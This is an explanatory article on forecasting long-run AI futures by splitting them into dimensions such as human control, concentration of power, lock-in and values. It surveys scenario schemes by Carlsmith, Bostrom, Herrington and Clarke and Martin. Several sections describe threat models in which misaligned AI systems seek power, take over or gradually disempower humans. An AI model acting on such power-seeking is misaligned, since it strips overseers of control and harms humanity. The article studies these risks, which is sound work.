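# Splitting long-run AI futures into separate dimensions

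## What it means to split the future into dimensions

Long-run AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what the world will be like decades or centuries after machines match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Nearly all researchers split this question into parts. Some list the ways outcomes could differ, such as who holds power. Others break a feared event into a chain of steps and estimate how likely each one is, or divide the value of the future into factors. A *dimension* is one variable along which possible futures differ. Much of the debate in the field is about which dimensions to use and what to do when they depend on each other.

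The subject became more urgent in November 2026, when forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even if it could hire the best human team in the world. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them gave even odds of a superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The biggest influence on their new forecasts was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that the AI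 company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks they have gone somewhat too far and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

Knowing when such a system will be built is not enough to predict the outcome. The same system, built in the same year, could lead to a world controlled entirely by a few people or to one that humans no longer control at all.

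### Description, probability and value

Splitting the future into dimensions can mean splitting its description, its probability or its value, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Splitting the future into dimensions means listing the ways outcomes can vary. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) sorts the lasting effects of AI into changes in science, cooperation, power, epistemics (how a society produces and judges information) and values. This kind of work produces statements without numbers, such as "humans keep control of AI, but a few of them own nearly all of it".

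Splitting the probability means replacing one hard estimate with several easier ones. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones hold.

Splitting the future's value means dividing how good the future is into separate parts. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the chance that humanity gets through this century without a near-total loss of value from how good the future would be if it does. Forethought's *Supplement* to those essays multiplies the two to approximate the future's expected value.

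Carlsmith carefully separates what happens from how bad it would be, which are easy to confuse. His fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and his sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. A reader could think the fifth premise is 90 percent likely and still doubt the sixth.

A chain of steps also covers far fewer futures than a set of descriptive dimensions. Carlsmith's premises describe one path to one disaster, and every other future, from a flourishing democracy to a nuclear war over chip factories, falls into a single leftover category. Carlsmith says that the argument concerns one specific worry among many. Descriptive dimensions can cover all of those futures, but listing them doesn't show which are likely.

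### Eight futures from three questions

For example, the future could be split using three yes-or-no questions about the world in 2100. Do humans keep control of AI? Is power widely shared? Can the people living under that year's arrangements later revise them?

Each question is a dimension, and each possible answer is a *state* of that dimension. A *scenario* fixes one state for every dimension. For example, in one scenario humans keep control, a few people hold the power, and nobody can undo this arrangement. Three questions with two answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 scenarios. A "no" to the question about revision means *lock-in*, the literature's term for an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust enough to last an extremely long time.

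If the answers exclude each other and leave no gaps, the eight scenarios form a *partition*, a set of categories that covers every possibility exactly once. Probabilities over a partition must add up to 100 percent, which makes it useful for forecasting. Clarke and Whittlestone's five areas overlap. A regime that uses AI surveillance to stay in power for centuries changes both the distribution of power and the values that steer the future, so it belongs in two of their areas. This overlap is fine in a survey, but it means that probabilities assigned to the five areas need not add up to 100 percent.

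Whether humanity keeps control of its future is harder to define than it seems. After the November update, Lifland wrote of a worry that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for human extinction and others for something much milder, like gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith describes borderline futures in which humans cannot dislodge a misaligned AI system and end up sharing power with it. Forecasters have to decide whether such futures count as keeping control before their probabilities have a clear meaning.

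Eight probabilities that must sum to 100 percent take seven separate estimates, since the last follows by subtraction. If the three dimensions are *independent*, meaning that learning the state of one would not change the probabilities for the others, then three estimates are enough, one per question. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 percent chance that humans keep control, a 30 percent chance that power is widely shared, and a 60 percent chance that people can later revise the arrangements. Multiplying fills in the whole table. The top row, where all three hold, is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144.

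| Humans keep control | Power widely shared | Revisable later | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 14.4% |
| yes | yes | no | 9.6% |
| yes | no | yes | 33.6% |
| yes | no | no | 22.4% |
| no | yes | yes | 3.6% |
| no | yes | no | 2.4% |
| no | no | yes | 8.4% |
| no | no | no | 5.6% |

Assuming independence saves many more estimates as the number of dimensions grows. Ten yes-or-no dimensions make 1,024 scenarios, which need 1,023 probability estimates in general but only 10 if the dimensions are independent. Many forecasters have considered opinions on ten questions about the year 2100, but none has them on a thousand.

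Independence is a claim about the world, and here it looks false. Humans lose control in 20 percent of the futures in the table, and it is hard to believe that people could still revise the arrangements later in three fifths of those. Carlsmith argues that if misaligned systems with long-term goals had already gained power that humans could not take back, they would probably have reason to keep gaining more. Clarke and Whittlestone make a similar point about human rulers, who could use AI to identify and suppress their opponents. If either argument is right, a "no" on control or on sharing makes a "no" on revision more likely, and the multiplication above gives wrong answers, sometimes badly wrong.

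The remedy is to estimate *conditional probabilities*, the probability of one thing given that another is true. The AI Futures Project's forecast is already one of these: it gives the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 given no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a reader who expects governments to step in should put the overall chance lower. With conditional probabilities, the chance of any scenario is

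P(control and sharing and revision) = P(control) × P(sharing | control) × P(revision | control and sharing),

where the upright bar means "given". This formula holds however the dimensions are related. If humans who keep control have a 35 percent chance of sharing power widely, and those who do both have a 75 percent chance of being able to revise things later, the best row of the table comes to 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.75 = 21 percent.

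Filling in the whole table this way takes one estimate for control, two for sharing (with control and without it) and four for revision, one for each combination of the other two answers. That makes seven again, so we lose the reduction we got by assuming independence. Some of the seven are also hard to estimate. One is the probability that people can still revise the arrangements if humans have lost control of AI but power is widely shared. That case can hardly arise if "widely shared" means shared among people, but it can if the phrase covers agents of any kind. Carlsmith describes such a case, in which many misaligned systems of similar ability compete and cooperate while humans have as little influence as chimpanzees do now.

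Dimensions can also move together without affecting each other if they share a *common cause*, a background condition that acts on several of them. The speed of AI progress is the obvious candidate. Carlsmith notes that rapid progress leaves less time to learn from early failures of control, and may turn a short lead over competitors into a large advantage. Fast progress would then make both loss of control and concentrated power more likely, even if neither led to the other. A forecaster who thinks that speed accounts for the whole connection can build a simple *joint model*, which assigns probabilities to combinations of states. It needs one estimate of the probability that progress is fast, then two for each dimension, one assuming fast progress and one assuming slow. For ten two-state dimensions, that is 21 estimates instead of the 1,023 needed without the common-cause assumption. For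 three dimensions, both approaches need seven, so the simple model needs fewer estimates only when there are four or more.

The *expected value* of the future is the average value of the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. In this example, the best scenario is worth 100 points. Scenarios where humans keep control are worth 40 points if one of the other two answers is "no" and 10 if both are. Scenarios where humans lose control are worth 0. With the probabilities in the table, the expected value is 14.4 + 17.3 + 2.2 + 0, or about 34 points.

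The zeros are a strong assumption, and they lead to the field's most contested term, *existential catastrophe*, which is an event that permanently destroys nearly all of the future's potential value. It need not kill anyone; MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment alongside extinction. Definitions vary in how much value must be lost. MacAskill's, like the one above, requires a near-total loss. Carlsmith starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's phrase, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but later settles for an event that "drastically reduces" the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. In one possible future, people live decent lives under a stable world government but achieve a tenth of what they might have. That could well be a catastrophe on Carlsmith's looser wording, while on MacAskill's it is more naturally a survival that went poorly. Two forecasters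 who agree on every fact about that world could therefore still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

### What splitting is for

The simplest reason to split the question is that it is too big to think about whole, and its parts are the kind of thing people study. Whether powerful AI systems will be affordable depends on engineering and cost, whether companies will rush to deploy them depends on incentives, and whether a misaligned system could turn a foothold into lasting dominance depends on factors such as computer security, money and access to hardware. Carlsmith goes through all of these. The overall estimate was about 5 percent in 2021 and rose above 10 percent a year later, but Carlsmith said the hope was more to set out the arguments so that people could debate them productively than to defend a particular figure. Someone who thinks 10 percent is absurdly high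 can identify which premise they think was given too high a probability.

Splitting is perhaps most clearly useful for explaining disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, examines why experts give such different dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It traces the differences to three questions: whether current methods will scale all the way to AGI, how quickly abilities spread through the economy once achieved, and how quickly abilities improve once AI reaches human level. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right, because one is forecasting an invention and the other its spread.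 The same gap appears within a single group. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Splitting does not remove all disagreement, as Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on definitions.

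The remaining reason to split the future into dimensions is that people want to know where to put their effort. Sarma and colleagues observe that a forecast giving some event a 20 percent chance is little use to an official who needs to know whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how a forecast shifts under different investments or diplomatic strategies. The toy example can do a little of this. Raising the chance that humans keep control by five percentage points adds about 2.1 points to the expected value. The same increase adds about 1.9 points for widely shared power and about 1.6 for revision. These differences are small, and they depend on values made up for the example. If the futures without human control were worth 20 points each instead of zero, control would drop from the best target to the worst.

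Points on a dimension don't measure how hard they are to gain, since five points on one dimension might take a year's work and five on another might be out of reach. MacAskill uses a split of this sort to argue that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as making sure humanity survives. MacAskill thinks the strongest counterargument is that nobody yet knows how much work on improving those futures can achieve.

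## Dimensions used to describe long-run outcomes

The toy example described outcomes by whether humans keep control of AI, whether power is widely shared, and whether people can later revise the arrangements. Accounts of how the world might settle after advanced AI often use these dimensions too, along with whose values guide decisions, whether animals and AI systems count morally, and how much of the reachable universe anyone uses. Most authors use only some of these dimensions, and those who use the same one often mean different things by it.

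### Who holds power, and how many

A dimension for who holds power needs more options than "humans" and "AI systems", because many accounts fall somewhere in between. *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, which compares the futures that people working on AI have in mind, separates a world of "helper" AIs from one of "autonomous" AIs. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopeful accounts, finds most of them ambiguous about whether humans still make the important decisions, live as protected beneficiaries of smarter systems, or give way to them entirely. In some visions people merge with AI, so it is unclear which side holds power.

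Definitions of "AI takeover" also differ. Herrington (2025), in *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, defines it as AI controlling the planet's resources with humans having no means of regaining control. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, define it as AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards making the most consequential decisions about the future. If a benevolent AI ruled permanently with everyone's approval, that would be a takeover under Herrington's definition but not under Clarke and Martin's.

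One dimension is how concentrated power is, from a single ruler to power shared by everybody. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the extreme as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. The world is far from that, since no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent. But Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* argues that superintelligence inherently pushes towards this extreme, because human labour soon becomes worthless and whoever can spend the most on running AI has greater cognitive abilities than anyone else.

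Discussions of concentrated power often leave unclear what the power is over. 80,000 Hours points out that someone who used AI to seize a national government would still be far from making all the important decisions, since no single institution makes them today. Herrington calls AI "centralised" when ten or fewer companies have nearly sole influence over its use. Ten rival companies would meet that definition, and so would ten companies that took instructions from voters. The future Herrington considers best is centralised in this sense, with a few firms controlling the AI and society choosing its values.

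### A ruler who governs through AI

Suppose that in 2100 one person rules the world through AI systems that command the armies, run the ministries and write the laws exactly as the ruler wishes, and nobody else has a say. Is this an AI takeover or an extreme concentration of human power?

80,000 Hours' account classifies this case as human power concentration, because one person chose the goals that now shape the future. Herrington's test also rules out a takeover, since a human can still take back control. Clarke and Martin's definition gives no clear answer. AI systems make most of the consequential decisions, so the classification depends on whether their goals are desirable by human standards, and they are desirable to one human but probably not to billions of others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doesn't need to choose between these classifications. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he considers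 a small group that controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals, and whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what those people value.

If a forecaster gives AI takeover a 10 percent chance and extreme human power concentration a 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 25 percent only if the categories are mutually exclusive, and a single regime might belong to both.

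One way to fix this is to define power as the ability to change the goals the AI systems pursue and have the change carried out. The ruler has power under this definition. If the ruler dies and the systems keep enforcing the old orders, no human has power any more, and the world has moved to the AI side of the dimension even though no AI seized power.

It is harder to decide who holds power when a ruler signs whatever the AI advisers draft. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours set in the 2030s, a council of American officials and executives oversees the country's AI development, while one company's AI systems draft the proposals, weigh the options and filter what council members read. The council's power is only formal, and the executives hold the real power. The council would probably have noticed just as little if the systems had been pursuing goals of their own. A usable definition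 has to make clear whether someone holds power if they could change the goals but would never learn of a reason to.

Once power has a definition, concentration becomes a separate question, namely how many of the holders must agree before the goals change. All four combinations are then possible:

| Who can change the goals | A few must agree | Many must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | One ruler with obedient AI systems | An electorate that sets the goals of AI |
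| AI systems | One superintelligence in charge of everything | Many AI systems that bargain with each other |

### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. This is usually called *gradual disempowerment*. The argument is that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. 80,000 Hours argues that even a selfish government has a reason to look after its citizens, because healthier and happier people are more productive, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would largely disappear. Elections might continue, but they could be too infrequent to matter in a world that changed very quickly.

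Clarke and Martin describe a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Organisations hand over law enforcement, management and logistics to AI systems trained to improve things that are easy to measure, such as reported crime or wealth on paper. The systems' goals slowly gain influence relative to human goals, and there is no particular point at which the process becomes irreversible. Clarke and Martin think there may be even odds that the systems would leave some humans alone, though mostly disempowered.

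Sceptics reply that this can't happen if each AI system faithfully serves the person who uses it. People would ask their AI advisers whether a way of running society would leave them powerless, and choose another if so. At the very least, shareholders and heads of government would ask. On this view, the danger is that a few humans grab power. Defenders of the argument respond that institutions, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, so the systems will serve institutions, which follow human interests less closely than they seem to. Even a prime minister often serves the government more than they control it. Much of this dispute is about how far the people at the top of institutions control them today.

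Gradual disempowerment is a problem for any forecast about an event, because the answer to "Will AI seize power by 2100?" could be "no" in a world where humans decide nothing. Herrington's test works better here because it is about a condition, whether humans have a means of regaining control, which a forecaster can assess at any date. The test still needs a cut-off, and a gradual loss of control has no natural one, so two people who agreed about every fact could date the loss decades apart.

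### Whose values, and who counts

The values that guide decisions could be those of one ruler or company, the present majority, many communities living side by side, or the AI systems themselves. They could also be the values people would hold after thinking harder. The best-known proposal of that kind is "coherent extrapolated volition", from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. A powerful system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, act where those wishes agree, and hold back where they don't. In a decentralised variant, each person has an AI agent that works out their wishes in this way, and the agents bargain over disagreements.

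Whose values shape the future is a separate dimension from who holds power. Whoever holds power usually imposes their own values, but an AI that nobody could overrule might carry out humanity's considered wishes, and an elected government might entrench values that its voters would come to regret. The dimension is vague about how anyone would check whose values an outcome reflects. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that nobody can straightforwardly verify an AI's account of what a person would want on reflection, and that it is hard to tell an AI that represents someone's preferences from one that subtly shapes them.

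Whether animals and AI systems count morally is a separate question. In Herrington's tree, the answer separates the best future from the fourth best, in which only humans benefit and factory farms may still exist. Forethought lists a regime of AI rights among its priorities. The states are usually "humans only", "humans and animals" and "every sentient being, including AI systems if they are sentient", though "count" could mean anything from a ban on cruelty to a vote. The last state also depends on whether AI systems have experiences at all, which nobody has established.

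Whether AI systems have lives that matter can reverse how we judge the other dimensions. If they do, a future that belongs to them might be good, and some people hold this view. *Mapping Positive Visions* leaves out such "successionist" futures because people disagree sharply about whether they are positive. It finds that most of the visions it covers treat AI systems as tools, threats or infrastructure.

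### How much of the universe anyone uses

Some futures stay on Earth and others spread across galaxies, so authors who think on a cosmic scale add a dimension for the share of reachable resources that goes to something valuable. Forethought's interest in the governance of deep space relates to this dimension, as does Bostrom's worry about a race to colonise space. In that race, the winners use everything they gain to send out more colony ships, until the race has consumed the resources. Such a future would use a great deal and achieve almost nothing, so the definition needs to cover what resources are used for as well as how much is used.

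The dimension also depends on an unstated assumption about how value grows with resources. For example, a deal with AI systems might leave humanity 1,000 galaxies out of a million. If value is proportional to resources, humans get 0.1 percent of the possible value, and the deal is an existential catastrophe under MacAskill's near-total-loss definition. If each tenfold increase in galaxies instead adds the same amount of value, starting from zero at one galaxy, humans get half of the possible value, because 1,000 galaxies is three tenfold increases out of a possible six.

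People may also want different parts of the universe. One proposal, "stratified utopia", assumes that people who care about family life or sacred places mostly want Earth and its surroundings, while utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible wherever it occurs, care most about the distant galaxies. If so, each group could get about 99 percent of what it wants. A single figure for the share of resources used can't show which parts each group gets.

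### Whether the arrangements can change

Lock-in determines whether the other dimensions matter for the long run, because a bad state need not last if people can leave it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open by delaying events that risk forcing civilisation onto one trajectory.

Authors disagree about how long an arrangement has to last. Bostrom requires an existential catastrophe to be permanent, so he calls a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years horrible but "endurable", because humanity as a whole could recover. Herrington considers states that dominate the next few centuries or the next millennium, and concedes that a disaster that returns the world to something like the Middle Ages is less stable than the other endings. A dictatorship that lasted 500 years and then fell would be a settled outcome for Herrington but might not be an existential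 catastrophe for Bostrom.

A rule against making permanent rules seems to need to be permanent itself. *Mapping Positive Visions* suggests partly resolving this by distinguishing lock-in from entrenchment. Constitutions are entrenched, since amending them takes broad agreement, but people do amend them. A framework for keeping options open could work the same way. The distinction blurs if change becomes hard enough, and large differences in capability might shrink the gap between "very hard" and "impossible". A scenario also needs to specify what is locked in, since the term could describe a world that fixes its rules about coexistence but leaves every community free to change how it lives, or one that fixes the way of life itself.

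### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom's 2002 scheme covers only disasters. He defines an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and divides such outcomes into four classes. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never reach posthumanity, his term for a civilisation transformed by radical new technology. In a *shriek*, posthumanity arrives but realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly loses nearly everything we value.

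The classes are based on how things end, whatever the cause. A superintelligence with badly chosen goals therefore appears in two classes, as a bang if it annihilates humankind and as a shriek if it takes over and builds a poor sort of world. Some cases still fit awkwardly. A machine that killed everyone and kept thinking would itself be intelligent life that came from Earth, so under a literal reading of the definition, this would not be a bang.

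Bostrom admits that the classes rest on value judgements, since deciding which futures are shrieks requires deciding what is desirable. If the most important thing is for people alive now to become posthuman, then even a smooth transition eighty years late would be a shriek, because almost all of them would be dead. Each class also includes an entry for "something unforeseen", which lets the scheme cover disasters nobody has thought of. That matters for one of Bostrom's two ways of estimating the odds of success, which is to add up the probabilities of the various disasters and subtract the total from one. The result is misleading if the list omits a disaster or counts one twice.

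### Schemes built on causes and paths

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), the English version of a 2018 Japanese paper, sorts futures by which limits machine intelligence will run into. Two limits concern the system's design: whether it can act without human instructions in a wide range of situations, and whether it can redesign itself to be more capable. Another two concern hardware. Computation needs a minimum of energy, and improving chips takes physical experiments that more thinking can't speed up. The last two arise from competition. A system needs far more computing power than its rivals to outwit them, because the difficulty of many prediction problems grows much faster than their size. A system spread over a large distance also reacts slowly, since signals can't travel faster than light.

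Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts. That is 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation, about 350,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit. The energy limit therefore allows a machine to match the brain's computation on similar power, though going far beyond it on conventional computers would take a great deal of power.

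The future branches into four scenarios, depending on which limits hold. If machines never become autonomous, they stay below human level, which is the *upper-bound* scenario. If they become autonomous but their performance levels off, the result is an *ecosystem* of interdependent AI systems that, like the internet, nobody can switch off. If one system could in principle dominate but treaties or rivalry hold it back, the world is *multipolar*. If one system overcomes every limit and can counter any move its opponents could make, it becomes a *singleton*. Luck can also matter, because a system with a brief lead may make it decisive before the others catch up.

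The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 leaves very little room for the upper-bound scenario. Takahashi also weakens the partition by saying that the multipolar scenario could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences, except that one of them might still come to dominate. The scheme does not distinguish outcomes by values either, such as whether a singleton serves everyone on Earth or nobody.

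In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven published AI takeover stories and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and what goals the systems pursue. For goals, they distinguished *outer* misalignment, in which developers train a system on an objective that isn't what people want, from *inner* misalignment, in which the system acquires a goal different from its training objective.

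| Story | AI progress | Systems taking over | What goes wrong with the goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | sudden | one | outer or inner |
| Flash economy | sudden | many | outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | gradual | many | outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | gradual | many | outer |
| Production Web | gradual | many | outer |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | gradual | many | inner |
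| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | gradual | one | outer or inner |

Three rows of the table are identical, but their stories end differently. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano's story about easily measured targets, some humans may survive. In *Production Web*, companies train systems simply to maximise output, and the systems eventually use up the water and oxygen that people need, so extinction is the only likely outcome. The variables can distinguish these stories only because Clarke and Martin treat outer misalignment as a matter of degree. The table reduces it to two states, which hides the difference in outcomes. Among the stories where a single system suddenly takes over, the outer and inner misalignment versions play out in much the same way, so the distinction adds little.

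Clarke and Martin did not aim to cover every disaster. They cite a survey of AI safety and governance researchers in which the median respondent assigned half of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI to *Brain in a box* and the two parts of *What failure looks like* combined. Most of the rest went to war, misuse and "other".

### A tree with twelve endings

Herrington tries to cover all outcomes, good and bad, with a tree of yes-or-no questions. These include whether a major catastrophe occurs, whether anyone creates superintelligence, whether researchers learn to align AI, and whether AI takes over. Later branches cover, for example, whether everyone dies, whether a few firms control AI, and whether most people would rather be alive than dead. Herrington gives numerical cut-offs for many of these questions. A catastrophe counts as major if the world has not regained its present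 level of technology a century later, and "everyone dies" means that the population falls by more than 99.9 percent within a century of the takeover.

Herrington's tree has eleven yes-or-no questions, which would make 2,048 scenarios in a full grid. It has only twelve endings because it applies each question only where it seems to matter. For example, it doesn't require an estimate of how concentrated corporate control of AI is in a world where AI has killed everyone. But the tree also leaves out some distinctions that still exist. It includes a question about animals and sentient AI systems when a few firms run AI on society's behalf, but has only one ending for worlds where many groups control their own superintelligence, whether or not those groups keep factory farms.

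Herrington ranks the endings by personal preference, from a flourishing society that respects other forms of consciousness down to an AI that maximises human suffering because someone flipped a minus sign in its training. Humanity never building superintelligence ranks third. Herrington expects the categories to overlap in value, so a good world in a low category may be better than a bad one in a higher category. Many worlds will also be ambiguous on at least one question. The cut-offs settle some of these cases, but Herrington defines a life worth living by what people "would prefer" if they were thinking clearly, and forecasters can't determine that from the cut-offs.

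### Positive visions that overlap

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts the literature on positive futures into five clusters. In the first, AI makes everyone so rich, and bargaining so easy, that people gain more from cooperation than from conflict. In liberal pluralist futures, different groups live by their own values and each person is guaranteed the right to leave. In waypoint futures, humanity puts off permanent choices while it reflects. In a cosmic bargain, humans accept a limited share of the universe from more powerful AI systems in return for survival. In preference extrapolation, AI works out what people would want on reflection.

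These clusters can overlap, and the post calls them ingredients to combine. Humanity might spend two centuries in reflection, then strike a bargain with AI systems, and then govern its share by liberal pluralist rules. This history belongs to three clusters. If a forecaster gave it a 40 percent chance and counted it in all three, it would add 120 percent to the total. To get categories that don't overlap, the forecaster could ask separately whether each cluster's conditions hold, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Some of these would contain almost no futures, because a pluralist denies that anyone has the authority to settle other people's values, and a central AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes would arguably have that authority.

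The post also distinguishes visions that specify a destination from those that specify a generator, meaning a process that should produce good outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. A cosmic bargain is a destination because its terms fix the shape of the future and are meant to close off other options. Liberal pluralism and waypoint futures are generators, which suit people who doubt that anyone yet knows what to aim for. Under these visions, closing off options counts as failure.

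A forecaster can check a destination by looking at the world on a given date, but a generator also depends on how the world got there. Suppose that by 2300 nearly everyone holds the same values. A liberal pluralist could accept this if people had freely come to agree, but would object if competition had eliminated every alternative. The two worlds might have the same state on every dimension of the outcome in 2300 and differ only in their histories.

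## How researchers choose dimensions

Because every added dimension multiplies the number of scenarios, researchers have to leave some dimensions out. They generally keep one if it makes a big difference to the outcome and nobody yet knows which state will hold. They also want its states to cover every possibility without overlapping, and the dimension to be roughly independent of the others. Ideally, people can observe or forecast its state and do something about it. Few projects apply all six criteria, and a dimension that does well on one often does badly on another.

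### A label that hid four dimensions

None of these criteria helps if a supposed dimension is really several. People who work on the ethics and governance of AI often sort issues into "near-term" and "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that these labels mix up four different variables:

| Dimension | Usual "near-term" end | Usual "long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
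| Capabilities | Today's AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Well understood | Speculative |
| Extremity | Any scale | Especially large scale |

One author cited by Prunkl and Whittlestone defines near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat all four variables as matters of degree, but even if each had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and "near-term" and "long-term" describe just two of them. The other 14 include the lasting effects of AI systems that already exist. An unfair algorithm in use today could deepen inequality in ways that later generations can't reverse, and researchers who use only the two labels may never study this.

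The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. The researchers Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Forecasts of a superhuman researcher in 2027 make the labels even less useful, because systems that counted as "long-term" in 2020 might exist next year.

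Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that their four dimensions are not fully independent, since anyone who wants to study very large impacts may have to accept speculative questions. The dimensions are still separate, because in realistic cases one can change while the others stay the same.

### Rating impact and uncertainty

Researchers often shorten a list of candidate dimensions by rating each one for impact and uncertainty and keeping those that rate high on both. A dimension whose state is already certain will be the same in every scenario, so it can be treated as a background assumption. If a dimension has little impact, scenarios that differ only on that dimension will be nearly the same.

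Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, use such an impact-uncertainty matrix. They searched a database of academic papers for work on AI's effects and future, then used an algorithm to sort the vocabulary of the results into six topics. They rated all six "high" for impact, so the shortlist depended only on uncertainty. They kept digital education, renewable energy and financial markets, which they rated "high" on uncertainty, and dropped molecular medicine, machine learning and healthcare, which they rated "medium".

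The paper gives no procedure for the ratings, so it's hard to tell whether other researchers would reach the same ones. A bigger problem is that the list of candidate dimensions can include only topics academics already write about often. It leaves out who holds power and whether people can later revise the arrangements.

The topics aren't yet dimensions, because a topic like "financial markets" has no states. Costa and Aparicio supply the states when they write their four scenarios, and in some of these the topics move together. All three go well in the optimistic scenario and badly in the economic downturn, so a single dimension for the health of the economy would capture much of the difference between those two futures.

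Defined scales make ratings easier to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about the severity of 24 risks, using a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) that describes each level for several kinds of harm. Someone still has to judge which harms are equally bad. For example, the scale puts authoritarian lock-in at the same level as more than 1 million deaths, but the study notes that it might belong with more than 100 million.

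### Checking that the states fit together

The clearest use of a partition comes from a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, which researches ways to improve predictions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked forecasters about four possible events:

- By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of things like banking, voting or travel.
- By 2030, experts think that pathogens able to cause human extinction will soon be feasible at fairly low cost.
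- By 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk of a repeat.
- By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power.

Each of the four events either happens or doesn't, which makes 16 scenarios. Seven forecasters gave a probability for every scenario, and the researchers made sure these summed to 100 percent. The forecasters also estimated the chance of human extinction from AI in each scenario, and could see the overall chance their answers implied. If that differed from the figure they had given earlier, some of their estimates had to be wrong. Two of the seven raised their overall estimates, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. However, more than half a year had passed since the main survey, so news about AI might explain the increases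 just as well as the exercise does.

Researchers can test whether events are independent using *cross-impact analysis*, which *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends to AI developers for especially important decisions. Experts estimate the probability of each event on its own, then again assuming each of the other events has happened, one at a time. Two events are independent if assuming one doesn't change the probability of the other. Six events require 36 estimates.

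Some researchers look for states that can't occur together. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of the long-run future of human technology, scores each pair of states from 0 to 3 for consistency and drops pairs that score 0 or 1. Each dropped pair is evidence that the two dimensions aren't independent, since a state in one rules out a state in the other.

Researchers can save work by checking for overlap between dimensions before scoring them. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), an AI model plays five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts discuss whether any proposed dimensions are redundant, then score how the remaining ones affect each other.

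### What people can observe and what they can change

Researchers can't observe the world in 2100, so they look for earlier signs of it. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) ask experts to name milestones on the way to transformative AI and to draw graphs of how they influence each other. They call the milestones that give early warning "canaries". Sarma and colleagues want planners to change their plans in response to such signs. For example, they would have planners revisit any assumption that advanced AI is far off once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or once they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

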